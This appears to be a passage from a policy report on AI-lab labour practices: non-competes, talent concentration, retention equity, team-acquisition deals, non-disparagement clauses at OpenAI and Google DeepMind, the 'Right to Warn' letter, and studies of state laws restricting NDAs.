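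That test would probably find little, because published policies are the easiest kind of safety knowledge to copy. A better test would use internal lab records showing when each lab adopted an evaluation, who suggested it and which incidents the lab avoided. Labs are unlikely to publish these records, but they might share them with an independent researcher under an NDA. Researchers would also need to measure capabilities in the same way, for example by checking whether a lab's models catch up faster after it hires from the leading lab.

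Even then, the problem from the patent studies would remain, because a lab may hire safety researchers after it has decided to improve its tests. If Britain limits non-competes and garden leave, researchers could reduce this problem by comparing labs that recruit heavily in London with labs that recruit mostly in California, where little would change. They would have to start collecting the records before the law takes effect.

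## Which firms gather the talent

Job restrictions also affect how many firms have skilled people, and they can raise or lower that number. Non-competes keep staff at their current employers and make new labs harder to found. Without non-competes, people can go to whoever pays most, and a few rich companies may end up with most of the best researchers.

The biggest AI labs have a strong advantage in bidding for researchers because the same discovery is worth more to a bigger lab. If a researcher finds a way to train models with 1% less computing power, a lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing saves $100 million a year, while a lab that spends $100 million saves only $1 million. The bigger lab could pay her up to a hundred times as much without losing money. A university or non-profit evaluator doesn't sell models, so it makes no comparable financial gain and has to attract her some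 other way.

### New firms where courts enforce non-competes

*Screening Spinouts* (2018), by Evan Starr, Natarajan Balasubramanian and Mariko Sakakibara, examines how non-competes affect new companies. It covers 5.5 million firms founded in 30 American states between 1990 and 2008. It focuses on spinouts whose founders stayed in their old employer's industry, since these are the founders a non-compete can stop.

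States that enforce non-competes strictly also differ from other states in taxes, industries and much else. Starr and colleagues therefore used law firms as a comparison group, because no state enforces a non-compete against a departing lawyer. In each state they measured the gap between same-industry spinouts and other new firms, first outside the legal profession and then within it. They subtracted the second gap from the first and tested whether the result varied with how strictly the state enforces non-competes. The subtraction removes anything that affects all spinouts in a state equally, such as a local shortage of investors.

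States that enforced non-competes more strictly had fewer same-industry spinouts, but these started larger, had higher-earning founders and were more likely to survive their first years. An earlier version of the paper, *Enforcing Covenants Not to Compete* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2014), found that a one-point rise in its enforcement index went with a 0.13 percentage point lower rate of spinout formation, 1.1% more employees at the start and a 0.12 point better chance of surviving the first year. In Maryland Smith Research's *How Noncompete Clauses Can Backfire* (2017), Starr says strict enforcement filters out the founders least likely to succeed. New firms outside the founder's old industry were as common in strict states as elsewhere, but they were smaller and failed sooner, perhaps because they too had trouble hiring people bound by non-competes.

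The study compares strict states with lenient ones but doesn't track what happens when a state changes its law. Jeffers (2024) tracks such changes in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, using job histories from LinkedIn. After enforcement became stricter, fewer people left knowledge-intensive jobs and fewer new firms entered the sectors that depend on them. Established firms in those sectors invested more in buildings and equipment. Both studies suggest that non-competes protect incumbents, though neither covers AI labs.

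Such a filter might not have stopped Anthropic's founders, who were well known and raised $124 million within months of leaving OpenAI. It would be more of a problem for a few researchers who want to start a small company that sells safety tests. Their old lab might struggle to convince a court that such a company competes with it, but the researchers would need money for lawyers to get a ruling.

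If Britain's promised reform frees people only to join start-ups and growing firms, it could weaken this filter without helping the richest bidders. But large labs could wait for a start-up to gather a good team and then hire that team.

### AI job moves from 2010 to 2022

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, by Donghang Li and colleagues, is the most detailed account of where AI workers go. They searched about 535 million employment records for jobs whose titles or descriptions contained any of 213 AI-related terms, then followed the people who left those jobs for another company. They counted moves within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia separately.

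Across the three markets combined, the top tenth of receiving firms took 73.0% of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. Li and colleagues also report the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every firm hires the same number and approaches 1 when one firm hires everybody. It is the expected gap in hires between two firms drawn at random (possibly the same one twice), divided by twice the average number of hires per firm.

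The Gini coefficient for AI workers across American firms was almost exactly 0.81 in 2022. Ten firms would have a coefficient of 0.81 if nine hired one AI worker each and the tenth hired 91, for an average of 10. Two random draws, with replacement, would pick the large firm and a small one 18% of the time, and those two firms differ by 90 workers. The expected difference is therefore 0.18 × 90 = 16.2, and dividing it by twice the average gives 16.2 ÷ 20 = 0.81. Across the three markets, the coefficient rose from 0.602 in 2010 to 0.785.

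Moves by other workers were even more concentrated. The Gini coefficient for these moves stayed near 0.885, and the top tenth of firms received about 83% of them throughout. AI hiring has therefore been approaching the high concentration that already existed in the rest of the labour market. Some of the rise may have come simply from growth in the number of AI workers. When few people work in AI, most firms that hire any of them hire only one or two, so the numbers can't differ much between those firms.

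The study also tests for preferential attachment, the tendency of firms that have already hired many people to attract more. It assumes that a firm with k past hires attracts new ones at a rate proportional to k^α. A firm with ten times as many past hires as another therefore attracts ten times as many new ones if α is 1, and more than ten times as many if α is above 1.

| | α, AI workers | α, other workers | Core firms that stay in the core each year, AI | Core firms that stay in the core each year, other |
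|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.046 | 0.965 | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Europe | 1.035 | 0.960 | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 1.239 | 0.972 | 32.0% | 79.8% |

In the United States, a firm with ten times as many past AI hires attracts 10^1.046, or about 11.1, times as many new ones. For other workers, the figure is about 9.2. The difference is real but modest. The method doesn't show whether past hires attract people or the firm was already rich and appealing.

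The last two columns of the table are more encouraging for newcomers. The "core" is the top tenth of firms by PageRank, a score that rises when a firm hires from other high-scoring firms. In the American network for AI workers, more than a quarter of core firms dropped out of the core each year, compared with fewer than one in ten in the network for other workers. So the leading firms took a growing share of AI workers, but the firms in that group changed more often. Some of this turnover is probably noise, because the AI network is smaller and a few hires can move a firm across the cutoff.

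A good position in the network may also help a company pay for more hiring. Li and colleagues found that companies that suddenly rose in the rankings were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that didn't. But better business prospects could have attracted both the workers and the investors.

The data stop in 2022, before most of the current boom, and cover only publicly traded companies. They therefore exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private, and the ten most central American firms include Walmart and General Motors. The study also doesn't compare places with different contract rules, so it can't show whether non-competes make AI talent more or less concentrated.

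### Who is winning the current contest

More recent figures, from companies that sell or use hiring data, show people moving to Anthropic. According to a 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, summarised by Fortune, engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If these ratios compare numbers of people, they partly reflect the older labs' larger staffs.

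Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Anthropic's rate was slightly higher than DeepMind's even though DeepMind can enforce non-competes against its staff in London and Anthropic can't against its staff in California.

Fortune (2026) later compared Zeki Data's figure for DeepMind, about two hires for each departure, with those of its rivals. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3, though the figures for DeepMind and its rivals cover different periods, and a young company has few people to lose. DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, according to Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*. Its contracts may have put some recruits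 off, but rapid expansion at OpenAI and Anthropic could explain the whole fall.

Free movement has also made it hard for some new labs to keep staff. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines and raised about $2 billion for it in July 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 several of its researchers were leaving, at least one of them for OpenAI. California's ban on non-competes, which had helped Murati hire her team, also left its members free to join competitors.

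### Pay that people lose by leaving

In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta disputed how common such offers were, and Altman had an obvious interest in making a rival look desperate. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he considered it unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

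Where a lab can't use a non-compete, it can make leaving expensive. Google's retention bonuses do this, and so does unvested equity. Suppose a researcher receives $8 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $6 million. If the company has tripled in value by then, she gives up $18 million. The hold is therefore strongest at the labs that are growing fastest, and it weakens if the company loses value. (OpenAI's exit papers went further and used equity that people had already earned to secure their silence.)

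Unvested equity harms competition between labs less than a non-compete does, because a rival that values an employee enough can compensate them for the equity they lose by leaving. But only a rich rival can afford to do that, so unvested equity favours large labs over small ones.

The comparison is different for safety. A non-compete normally wouldn't stop her from joining a university or a government institute, because neither competes with her lab. Losing $18 million might well stop her, and no university would make up the loss. California's rule lets her take such a job, but labs' retention methods there make it very costly.

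### Hiring a team without buying the company

A large company can also take most of a start-up's team at once. In a hire-and-license deal, it hires the founders or much of the technical staff and pays for a licence to the technology, while the start-up continues to exist. In California the company could usually hire the staff without such a deal. The licence probably matters because it lets the staff keep using what they built without risking a trade-secret suit. The fee also compensates investors, who are left owning a company without its best people.

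In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, including two of its founders. It paid about $650 million for access to Inflection's models, according to a letter to antitrust officials from US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026). The FTC opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had arranged the deal to avoid a merger review.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treated the deal as a merger. The regulator reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without continued development, so the team is the core of the business. Hiring a team with the relevant know-how, "even without further assets", may therefore count as a merger under British law. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) still cleared the deal that September, because Inflection had few users and competitors could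 easily copy its features. The test concerns competition for customers, so if a large lab hired another lab's whole safety team, the regulator could perhaps review the deal but would have little reason to object unless customers lost out.

In December 2025, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, made a much larger deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from Groq and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion in a letter to Nvidia, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to escape antitrust scrutiny. The department could fine Nvidia but probably won't try to undo the deal.

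The case is difficult because antitrust law generally depends on whether control of a company has changed hands. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) notes that a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control, and that Groq still exists. But the senators cite a federal regulation that requires officials to disregard any arrangement meant to avoid merger rules and to judge the substance of the transaction. Nvidia says the deal rewarded entrepreneurs and promoted innovation.

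In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a licence to the software that Poolside, another start-up, used to build its models. It also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and invested $1 billion in the rest of the company, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Poolside's chief executive had recently said the company had fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, so the offers may have covered nearly all of them.

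Poolside told its investors that it had lost a cluster of 40,000 chips because it couldn't raise $2 billion within six weeks. It also said that next year's leading models would need far more than ten times the computing power it had hoped to use. If this account is right, Poolside gave up the race because it lacked chips, which made its staff available. No change to non-compete law would have prevented that. Contracts may influence which of the rich labs a researcher joins, but the cost of computing has more effect on how many such labs there are.

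### Who is left to check the labs

None of these figures separates safety researchers from other technical staff. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety. His count was rough, and the field has probably grown since, but it is small enough that one lab's hiring drive could change who does the work.

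Universities were losing AI researchers well before the current boom. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Safety researchers may be more willing than others to accept lower pay, but they still need to study large models, which universities can rarely afford to train.

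Some people move the other way. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart in 2024. Governments benefit from free movement in such cases, as METR did, though people this prominent may care less than most about what they give up.

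There is a reasonable case for having most safety researchers inside a few labs. They can study models that outsiders can't see and get problems fixed before release. If only a handful of companies can build the most dangerous models, those companies need their skills most. The case is stronger if the researchers are spread across all of those companies. If most gather at the lab with the best reputation for safety, the other labs may be building equally powerful models with fewer people who know how to test them.

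Gathering safety researchers at a leading lab does nothing for outside checks. Suppose the lab has 200 safety researchers and an outside evaluator has ten. If the lab hires two of the evaluator's researchers, its team grows by 1% while the evaluator loses a fifth of its researchers. The lab may then understand its tests better than anyone who is supposed to check them. Its researchers can raise problems internally, but their contracts limit what they can tell anyone else, and they own shares whose value depends on the company's success.

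A lab could make it easier for employees to leave for public service by letting their equity continue to vest while they work at a government institute. That would remove much of the cost of leaving, but the institute would then employ people with a financial stake in a company it tests. The institute could keep them from working on their old lab's models, but it would lose the help of the people who know those models best. A cash payment on departure, fixed in advance, would avoid most of this conflict of interest, though the lab would still be giving money to people who go on to test its models.

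## Clauses that stop staff from criticising an AI lab

A researcher who leaves a lab because she thinks it takes too many risks may want to say so publicly. Trade-secret law doesn't stop her if she reveals no secrets, but a non-disparagement clause can stop her. The best-documented case is OpenAI's, because former employees gave its exit papers to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who described them in two Vox reports in May 2024.

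### OpenAI's exit papers before May 2024

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which work much like shares. People who resigned got a letter telling them they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. A new hire who read her contract closely might have noticed that she would have to sign a release when she left, but she would not have known what else OpenAI would put in it.

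*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes Piper's reports on the main terms of OpenAI's agreement with former employees. The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Most companies that want such silence offer severance pay in exchange, whereas OpenAI offered people equity they had already earned. In the excerpt on AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), Piper calls the threat to vested equity severe and fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

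In practice, departing staff had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most people signed under this pressure. When one person refused the first version and got legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead said that it could prevent him from selling it. OpenAI was a private company, so staff who were excluded from the sales it organised would normally have had no way to turn their units into cash.

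### Altman's apology and the release

The day after Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even from people who refused to sign. He also wrote that the provision embarrassed him and that he hadn't known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*.

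Piper's second report made this harder to believe. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* noted that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that put departing employees' equity at risk. Altman signed the founding papers of the holding company that managed the equity, but a chief executive may well sign such papers without reading every page. The signature of Jason Kwon, another senior executive, is stronger evidence because it was on the letter to departing staff, which plainly stated the 60-day condition.

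According to CNBC, which saw the memo, OpenAI told former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not cancel any, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, and it dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement clauses unless the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Each side of a mutual clause had given something up and might not want to release the other. However, senior staff are the most able to negotiate mutual clauses, and they probably know the most. OpenAI hasn't said how many people the exception covers. The release also left everyone's confidentiality duties in place, so a former employee could now say that she distrusted OpenAI's safety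 testing but might still be unable to say what she had seen.

### The price of speaking

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. This put nearly $2 million at stake, or about $1.7 million according to The New York Times. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that the money was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, and that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company.

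Suppose another leaver has $2 million in vested units and believes there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she spoke out. Her expected cost of speaking is

0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000

The model of believed enforcement from the recruiter experiment also applies here, with vested equity at stake instead of a new job. $100,000 is a lot for her to lose by giving an interview, since the public gets nearly all of the benefit from her warning.

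The simple estimate is too low for someone whose savings are mostly in one company. Economists often assume that losing a given share of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. If the units are 85% of what she owns, her total wealth is about $2.35 million. On that assumption, a 5% risk of losing the units is as bad as a certain loss of 1 − 0.15^0.05, or about 9%, of her total wealth. That is roughly $213,000, more than twice the simple estimate.

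Secrecy further raises the expected cost of criticism because it keeps her from learning how the company treats critics. When a former colleague criticises OpenAI in public, she can't tell whether he signed the agreement and got away with breaking it, or never signed it. If he signed, he isn't allowed to tell her. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb, estimates the chance of something that has not happened in n known cases as 1 ÷ (n + 2). If she knows of 18 people who broke the agreement and kept their equity, the rule puts her chance of losing hers at 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If secrecy means that she has heard of only three, the rule gives 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, and her expected cost is $400,000, even though the company's behaviour is the same.

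The threat to block sales adds a separate cost. Say she thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI would exclude her from future sales if it didn't cancel her units, and that units she can't sell for years are worth half as much to her, a loss of $1,000,000. With a 5% chance of cancellation, this adds 0.95 × 0.30 × $1,000,000 = $285,000, nearly three times the cost of the cancellation threat.

| What the leaver believes | Expected cost of speaking |
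|---|---|
| 5% chance of cancellation | $100,000 |
| 20% chance of cancellation, because secrecy hides past cases | $400,000 |
| 5% chance of cancellation, otherwise a 30% chance of exclusion from sales | $385,000 |
| 20% chance of cancellation, otherwise a 30% chance of exclusion from sales | $640,000 |

These probabilities are invented, but there were reasons to take the threat of being left out of sales seriously. Leaving someone out of a sale doesn't formally take anything from her, so a company may seem more likely to do that than to cancel her units. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two past sales, OpenAI had let former employees sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI then promised to treat both groups the same.

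Kokotajlo seems to have put his own risk of losing the equity far above 5%, because he wrote about the equity as something he had given up. At 100%, the cost of refusing to sign is the full $2 million, and he still refused. He kept the equity because OpenAI changed its policy a month later. A company can tolerate a few refusals like his if nearly everyone else signs.

Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back any equity is weak evidence about whether the provision did harm. If departing employees believe a threat, they sign and stay quiet, and the company never has to carry it out. One would therefore expect no enforcement whether everyone ignored the clause or everyone obeyed it. Piper's reporting suggests that people obeyed it, since she wrote that no former employee was talking when OpenAI's safety leaders resigned that month. But some former employees may have had nothing critical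 to say, and nobody has measured how many the agreement silenced.

### The dispute at Google DeepMind

The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that staff at Google DeepMind in London were protesting against a similar clause. The newspaper had reviewed one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The contract barred the employee who signed it from criticising Google publicly, even after leaving. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, points out that the ban had no end date.

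DeepMind's staff agreed to this ban when they took the job, not when they left, and none of the reports connect it to equity. Google would have a harder time using shares as a threat, because its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded and employees can sell their shares soon after they vest. An employee who broke the ban would instead risk a lawsuit.

The protest began after two researchers resigned in October over Google's military work, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026). One of them, the research engineer Sofia Liguori, explained her reasons to the BBC and to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She argued that talking about facts is not criticism, according to Wang's (2026) account of the BBC interview on the Chinese news site Guancha. Relying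 on that argument would be risky, because a non-disparagement clause can cover true statements.

Liguori told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had long been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different". Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) reproduces an X post by Andreas Kirsch, the other researcher who resigned, in which he wrote that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. Liguori also told Ette Media that there is a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries", which is close to the result of the recruiter experiment.

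Dozens of DeepMind staff then discussed the ban on an internal platform, where some criticised it openly and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Spider's Web.

A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, Breese reports. A spokesperson said that Google had removed the ban on criticism by former employees from its contracts for new hires. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* also quotes the spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." Google points to internal channels where staff can report concerns.

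The workers want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too. They say they are still unsure what they can say, despite an executive's assurance.

The workers have a point about the assurance, which lowers the risk of a lawsuit but doesn't remove it. Suppose a former employee thinks a lawsuit would cost her £300,000, including Google's legal fees if she lost, and that the chance of one was 5% before the assurance and is 1% now. Her expected cost falls from £15,000 to £3,000, but only deleting the clause would bring it to zero. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to enforce its contractual rights if someone has relied on that promise, but the company can often withdraw it for the future by giving reasonable notice. A lifetime ban could easily still be in force after the executive who made the promise has left.

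The assurance also doesn't protect current Google employees, because it covers only criticism after they leave. The change for new hires has the same limit. An employee who wants to warn the public without breaking her contract would therefore have to resign first, and lose access to whatever worried her. Google hasn't disclosed how many people have the lifetime ban, according to Radar Digital. If Google doesn't intend to enforce the ban against former staff, it would lose very little by deleting it.

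### What other labs ask of their staff

Anthropic has also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this on LessWrong in July 2024 and said that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether the person could mention the clause. He wrote that Anthropic was removing these terms from its standard agreements, that anyone who had signed such a clause was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

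Anthropic put a similar commitment into the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, a non-disparagement clause must not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. This commitment goes further than Google's assurance because it is in writing and includes current employees. But it protects only safety concerns, and a complaint about a military contract, for example, may not clearly count as one. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, as it did when it dropped its promise to pause development. The number of people who signed the older agreements is not public.

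xAI's standard confidentiality agreement, which became public through its lawsuit against Xuechen Li, defines confidential information broadly enough to cover many safety concerns. It is unknown whether xAI also makes people promise not to criticise it. A 2024 complaint by US labour officials alleged that SpaceX, which xAI joined in February 2026, had used such promises in severance agreements, but xAI's agreements may be different.

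Meta has shown that it will enforce a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed one in her 2017 severance agreement. In March 2025 she published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta went to an arbitrator, who ordered her within days to stop promoting the book. A British MP later said that she faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Wynn-Williams didn't work on AI, and it isn't publicly known whether Meta's AI researchers sign the same terms, especially if they resign and get no severance. Still, any who did sign would have good reason to think the chance of enforcement is well above 5%.

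Microsoft announced in 2022 that its US settlement and separation agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or a breach of wage law. That list does not include concerns about unsafe AI models. Microsoft has not published the terms that its AI researchers sign, so it is unclear whether they can criticise its safety work after they leave.

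Most of this information comes from leaks, lawsuits and replies to public criticism. A researcher comparing job offers would struggle to learn which lab would let her criticise it later, so labs have little reason to compete for staff by offering better terms.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's memo, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo signed by name, but six others stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

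It asked AI companies to accept four principles. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate against such criticism by withholding vested benefits. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would also let staff raise these concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets were protected. And they would not retaliate against anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

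OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. The company runs that hotline, so it doesn't meet the second demand, which was for a route to people outside the company. OpenAI had met much of the first demand before the letter appeared by releasing former staff from clauses against criticism, and Anthropic's policy later did the same for safety concerns. DeepMind's staff were still making that demand in November 2026.

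Labs have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A rival could use an unreleased training method, and a criminal could use a detailed description of how a model helped someone make a weapon. Staff may also write more frankly about a model's faults if they don't expect a colleague to publish their messages.

These reasons support NDAs much better than they support bans on criticism. A former employee who says her lab rushed its safety tests need not reveal any method or weapon. Employers can reply that critics are sometimes wrong. Spider's Web points out that an employee who criticises her employer isn't necessarily impartial, and that she may misjudge a risk or not know the whole context. The company may also be unable to answer her without revealing secrets. But defamation law already lets a company sue over damaging false statements, so a non-disparagement clause mainly adds power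 over true statements and honest opinions.

A company can also argue that a worker who accepts severance in return for silence has made a fair trade. That argument is reasonable if she negotiated the clause with a lawyer and could have refused it without losing anything she had earned. It doesn't apply to OpenAI's old exit papers, and it is weak for DeepMind's contracts if some people didn't know what they had signed.

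The letter's fourth principle is the hardest for employers to accept, because it would protect people who disclose real secrets. The signatories agreed that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but the letter doesn't specify who decides that the process has failed. An employee with that power could disclose a valuable secret just because they disagreed with the board's answer, while a lab could hide a dangerous problem by never admitting that the process had failed. An independent body could decide instead, but it would need access to the lab's confidential information and enough expertise to judge the risk.

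## What happens when the law narrows silence clauses

The "Right to Warn" letter asked AI companies to give up silence clauses voluntarily. By then, three American states had laws limiting such clauses in every industry. Economists have compared what workers disclosed in those states with what workers disclosed elsewhere, but none of their studies reports on AI labs separately.

### The laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois

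The laws followed the #MeToo movement, which drew attention to contracts that hid sexual harassment. For example, the film producer Harvey Weinstein had used confidential settlements to keep accusers quiet for decades. Many states responded with rules that covered only sexual harassment, but the rules in these three covered more.

| State | In force from | What an employment contract may no longer hide | Contracts signed earlier |
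|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2019 | Any unlawful act in the workplace | Covered |
| New Jersey | 18 March 2019 | Discrimination, retaliation and harassment | Not covered |
| Illinois | 1 January 2020 | Discrimination, retaliation and harassment, unless the worker could negotiate the clause | Not covered |

All three laws also forbid employers from retaliating against workers who use the new right, but they leave NDAs in force for trade secrets. A worker in New Jersey can describe how her manager harassed her but still can't reveal her employer's customer list.

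### What workers wrote on Glassdoor

Glassdoor is a website where workers anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars and describe the pros and cons of the job. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) uses millions of these reviews to test whether the three laws made workers more critical. Anonymity already gives reviewers some protection, which should make any effect of the laws smaller. That protection is incomplete, because employers have brought more than 100 lawsuits to make Glassdoor identify reviewers.

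Comparing the three states with the rest of the country could mislead, because these states also passed other measures against harassment, such as new training rules. If those measures improved workplaces, they would raise ratings and hide some of the laws' effect. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr's 2022 draft, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, therefore compares industries too. It takes each industry's NDA use from a 2017 survey of 33,000 workers, which found NDAs among 41% of workers in construction and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If NDAs had been keeping people quiet, ratings should fall most in the industries that use them most, and only in the three states.

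Suppose ratings in California fall by 0.15 stars in consulting and 0.05 in construction, while in Texas they fall by 0.03 and 0.01. Consulting ratings then fall by 0.10 stars more than construction ratings in California and 0.02 more in Texas, and the method attributes the difference, 0.08 stars, to the law. These numbers are invented, but 0.08 is about what the draft estimates for two industries this far apart.

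The draft calculates the total effect by multiplying its coefficient of −0.270 by 0.6, roughly the average share of workers with an NDA. This gives a fall of 0.16 stars, or 4.7% of the average rating. *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works, puts the published estimate higher, at about 6%, which is about 0.2 stars.

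This calculation assumes that the effect shrinks steadily to zero as NDA use does. That is sensible, since a law about NDAs should change little where nobody has one, but no industry in the data has NDA use close to zero. A simpler comparison in the draft, of only the industries with high NDA use, finds a fall of 1.2%. The researchers have good reason to expect that figure to be too low because of the other measures against harassment. Still, the evidence that ratings fell is stronger than the evidence for the 6% figure.

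The text of the reviews also changed. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, or from about 19 to 24 in every 1,000 reviews if we apply the published increase to the draft's average. The "Cons" section became about 8% longer while the "Pros" section stayed the same length, and advice to management rose by 6%. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details such as their job title. Critical reviewers normally hide more than others do, so if workplaces had simply got worse, concealment would probably have increased. More likely, people became less afraid to report existing problems.

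Ratings fell mostly at firms whose ratings were already low, which widened the gap between good and bad employers. When two firms both show 3.8 stars because one of them has silenced its critics, the better firm gains little from treating its staff well. Sockin and his co-authors call this an externality, because the contract also harms job seekers and better employers who never signed it. In the draft, they called their evidence on this point suggestive and somewhat noisy, so it is less certain than the change in the reviews.

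### What reached the newspapers

The public is more likely to learn about a dangerous AI model from a reporter than from Glassdoor. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) counted business-press articles about 2,293 public companies from 2018 to 2021. After the laws took effect, companies headquartered in the three states got about 0.24 more articles a quarter, or roughly one more a year, than the comparison with other companies would predict. The average was 3.9 articles a quarter.

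The additional articles dealt with legal issues, corporate social responsibility and crime, while coverage of earnings and other financial matters didn't change. Non-financial news became slightly more negative. Share prices reacted more strongly to negative articles, which suggests that investors were learning something new.

To check whether employees were the source of the extra coverage, Holstead and colleagues searched the full articles for phrases such as "people familiar with the matter". The number of such articles rose by 0.015 per company per quarter, or about one more a year for every 17 companies. Some of those anonymous sources may not have been employees, and many conversations with employees are never mentioned in an article. The result supports their explanation, but these articles account for only a small part of the extra coverage.

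The increase in non-financial news came only from companies that had large workforces and already received heavy press coverage. Holstead and colleagues suggest that large companies have more trouble working out who talked. But reporters often want to write about large companies, so the links to workforce size and press coverage may have the same cause.

### Inspectors and injuries

Workers can also report problems to an agency with the power to act. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, studied reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In states that restricted NDAs, whistleblowers prompted more inspections than in other states, and recorded violations rose. The effect was stronger in industries that use many NDAs and at firms with long working hours. Injuries then fell at sites OSHA inspected after a whistleblower's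 report. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

The Glassdoor researchers' draft contains evidence in the same direction. It estimates that inspections prompted by complaints rose by 43%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true change could be zero. The pandemic, which began soon after the laws took effect, also gave workers new reasons to complain.

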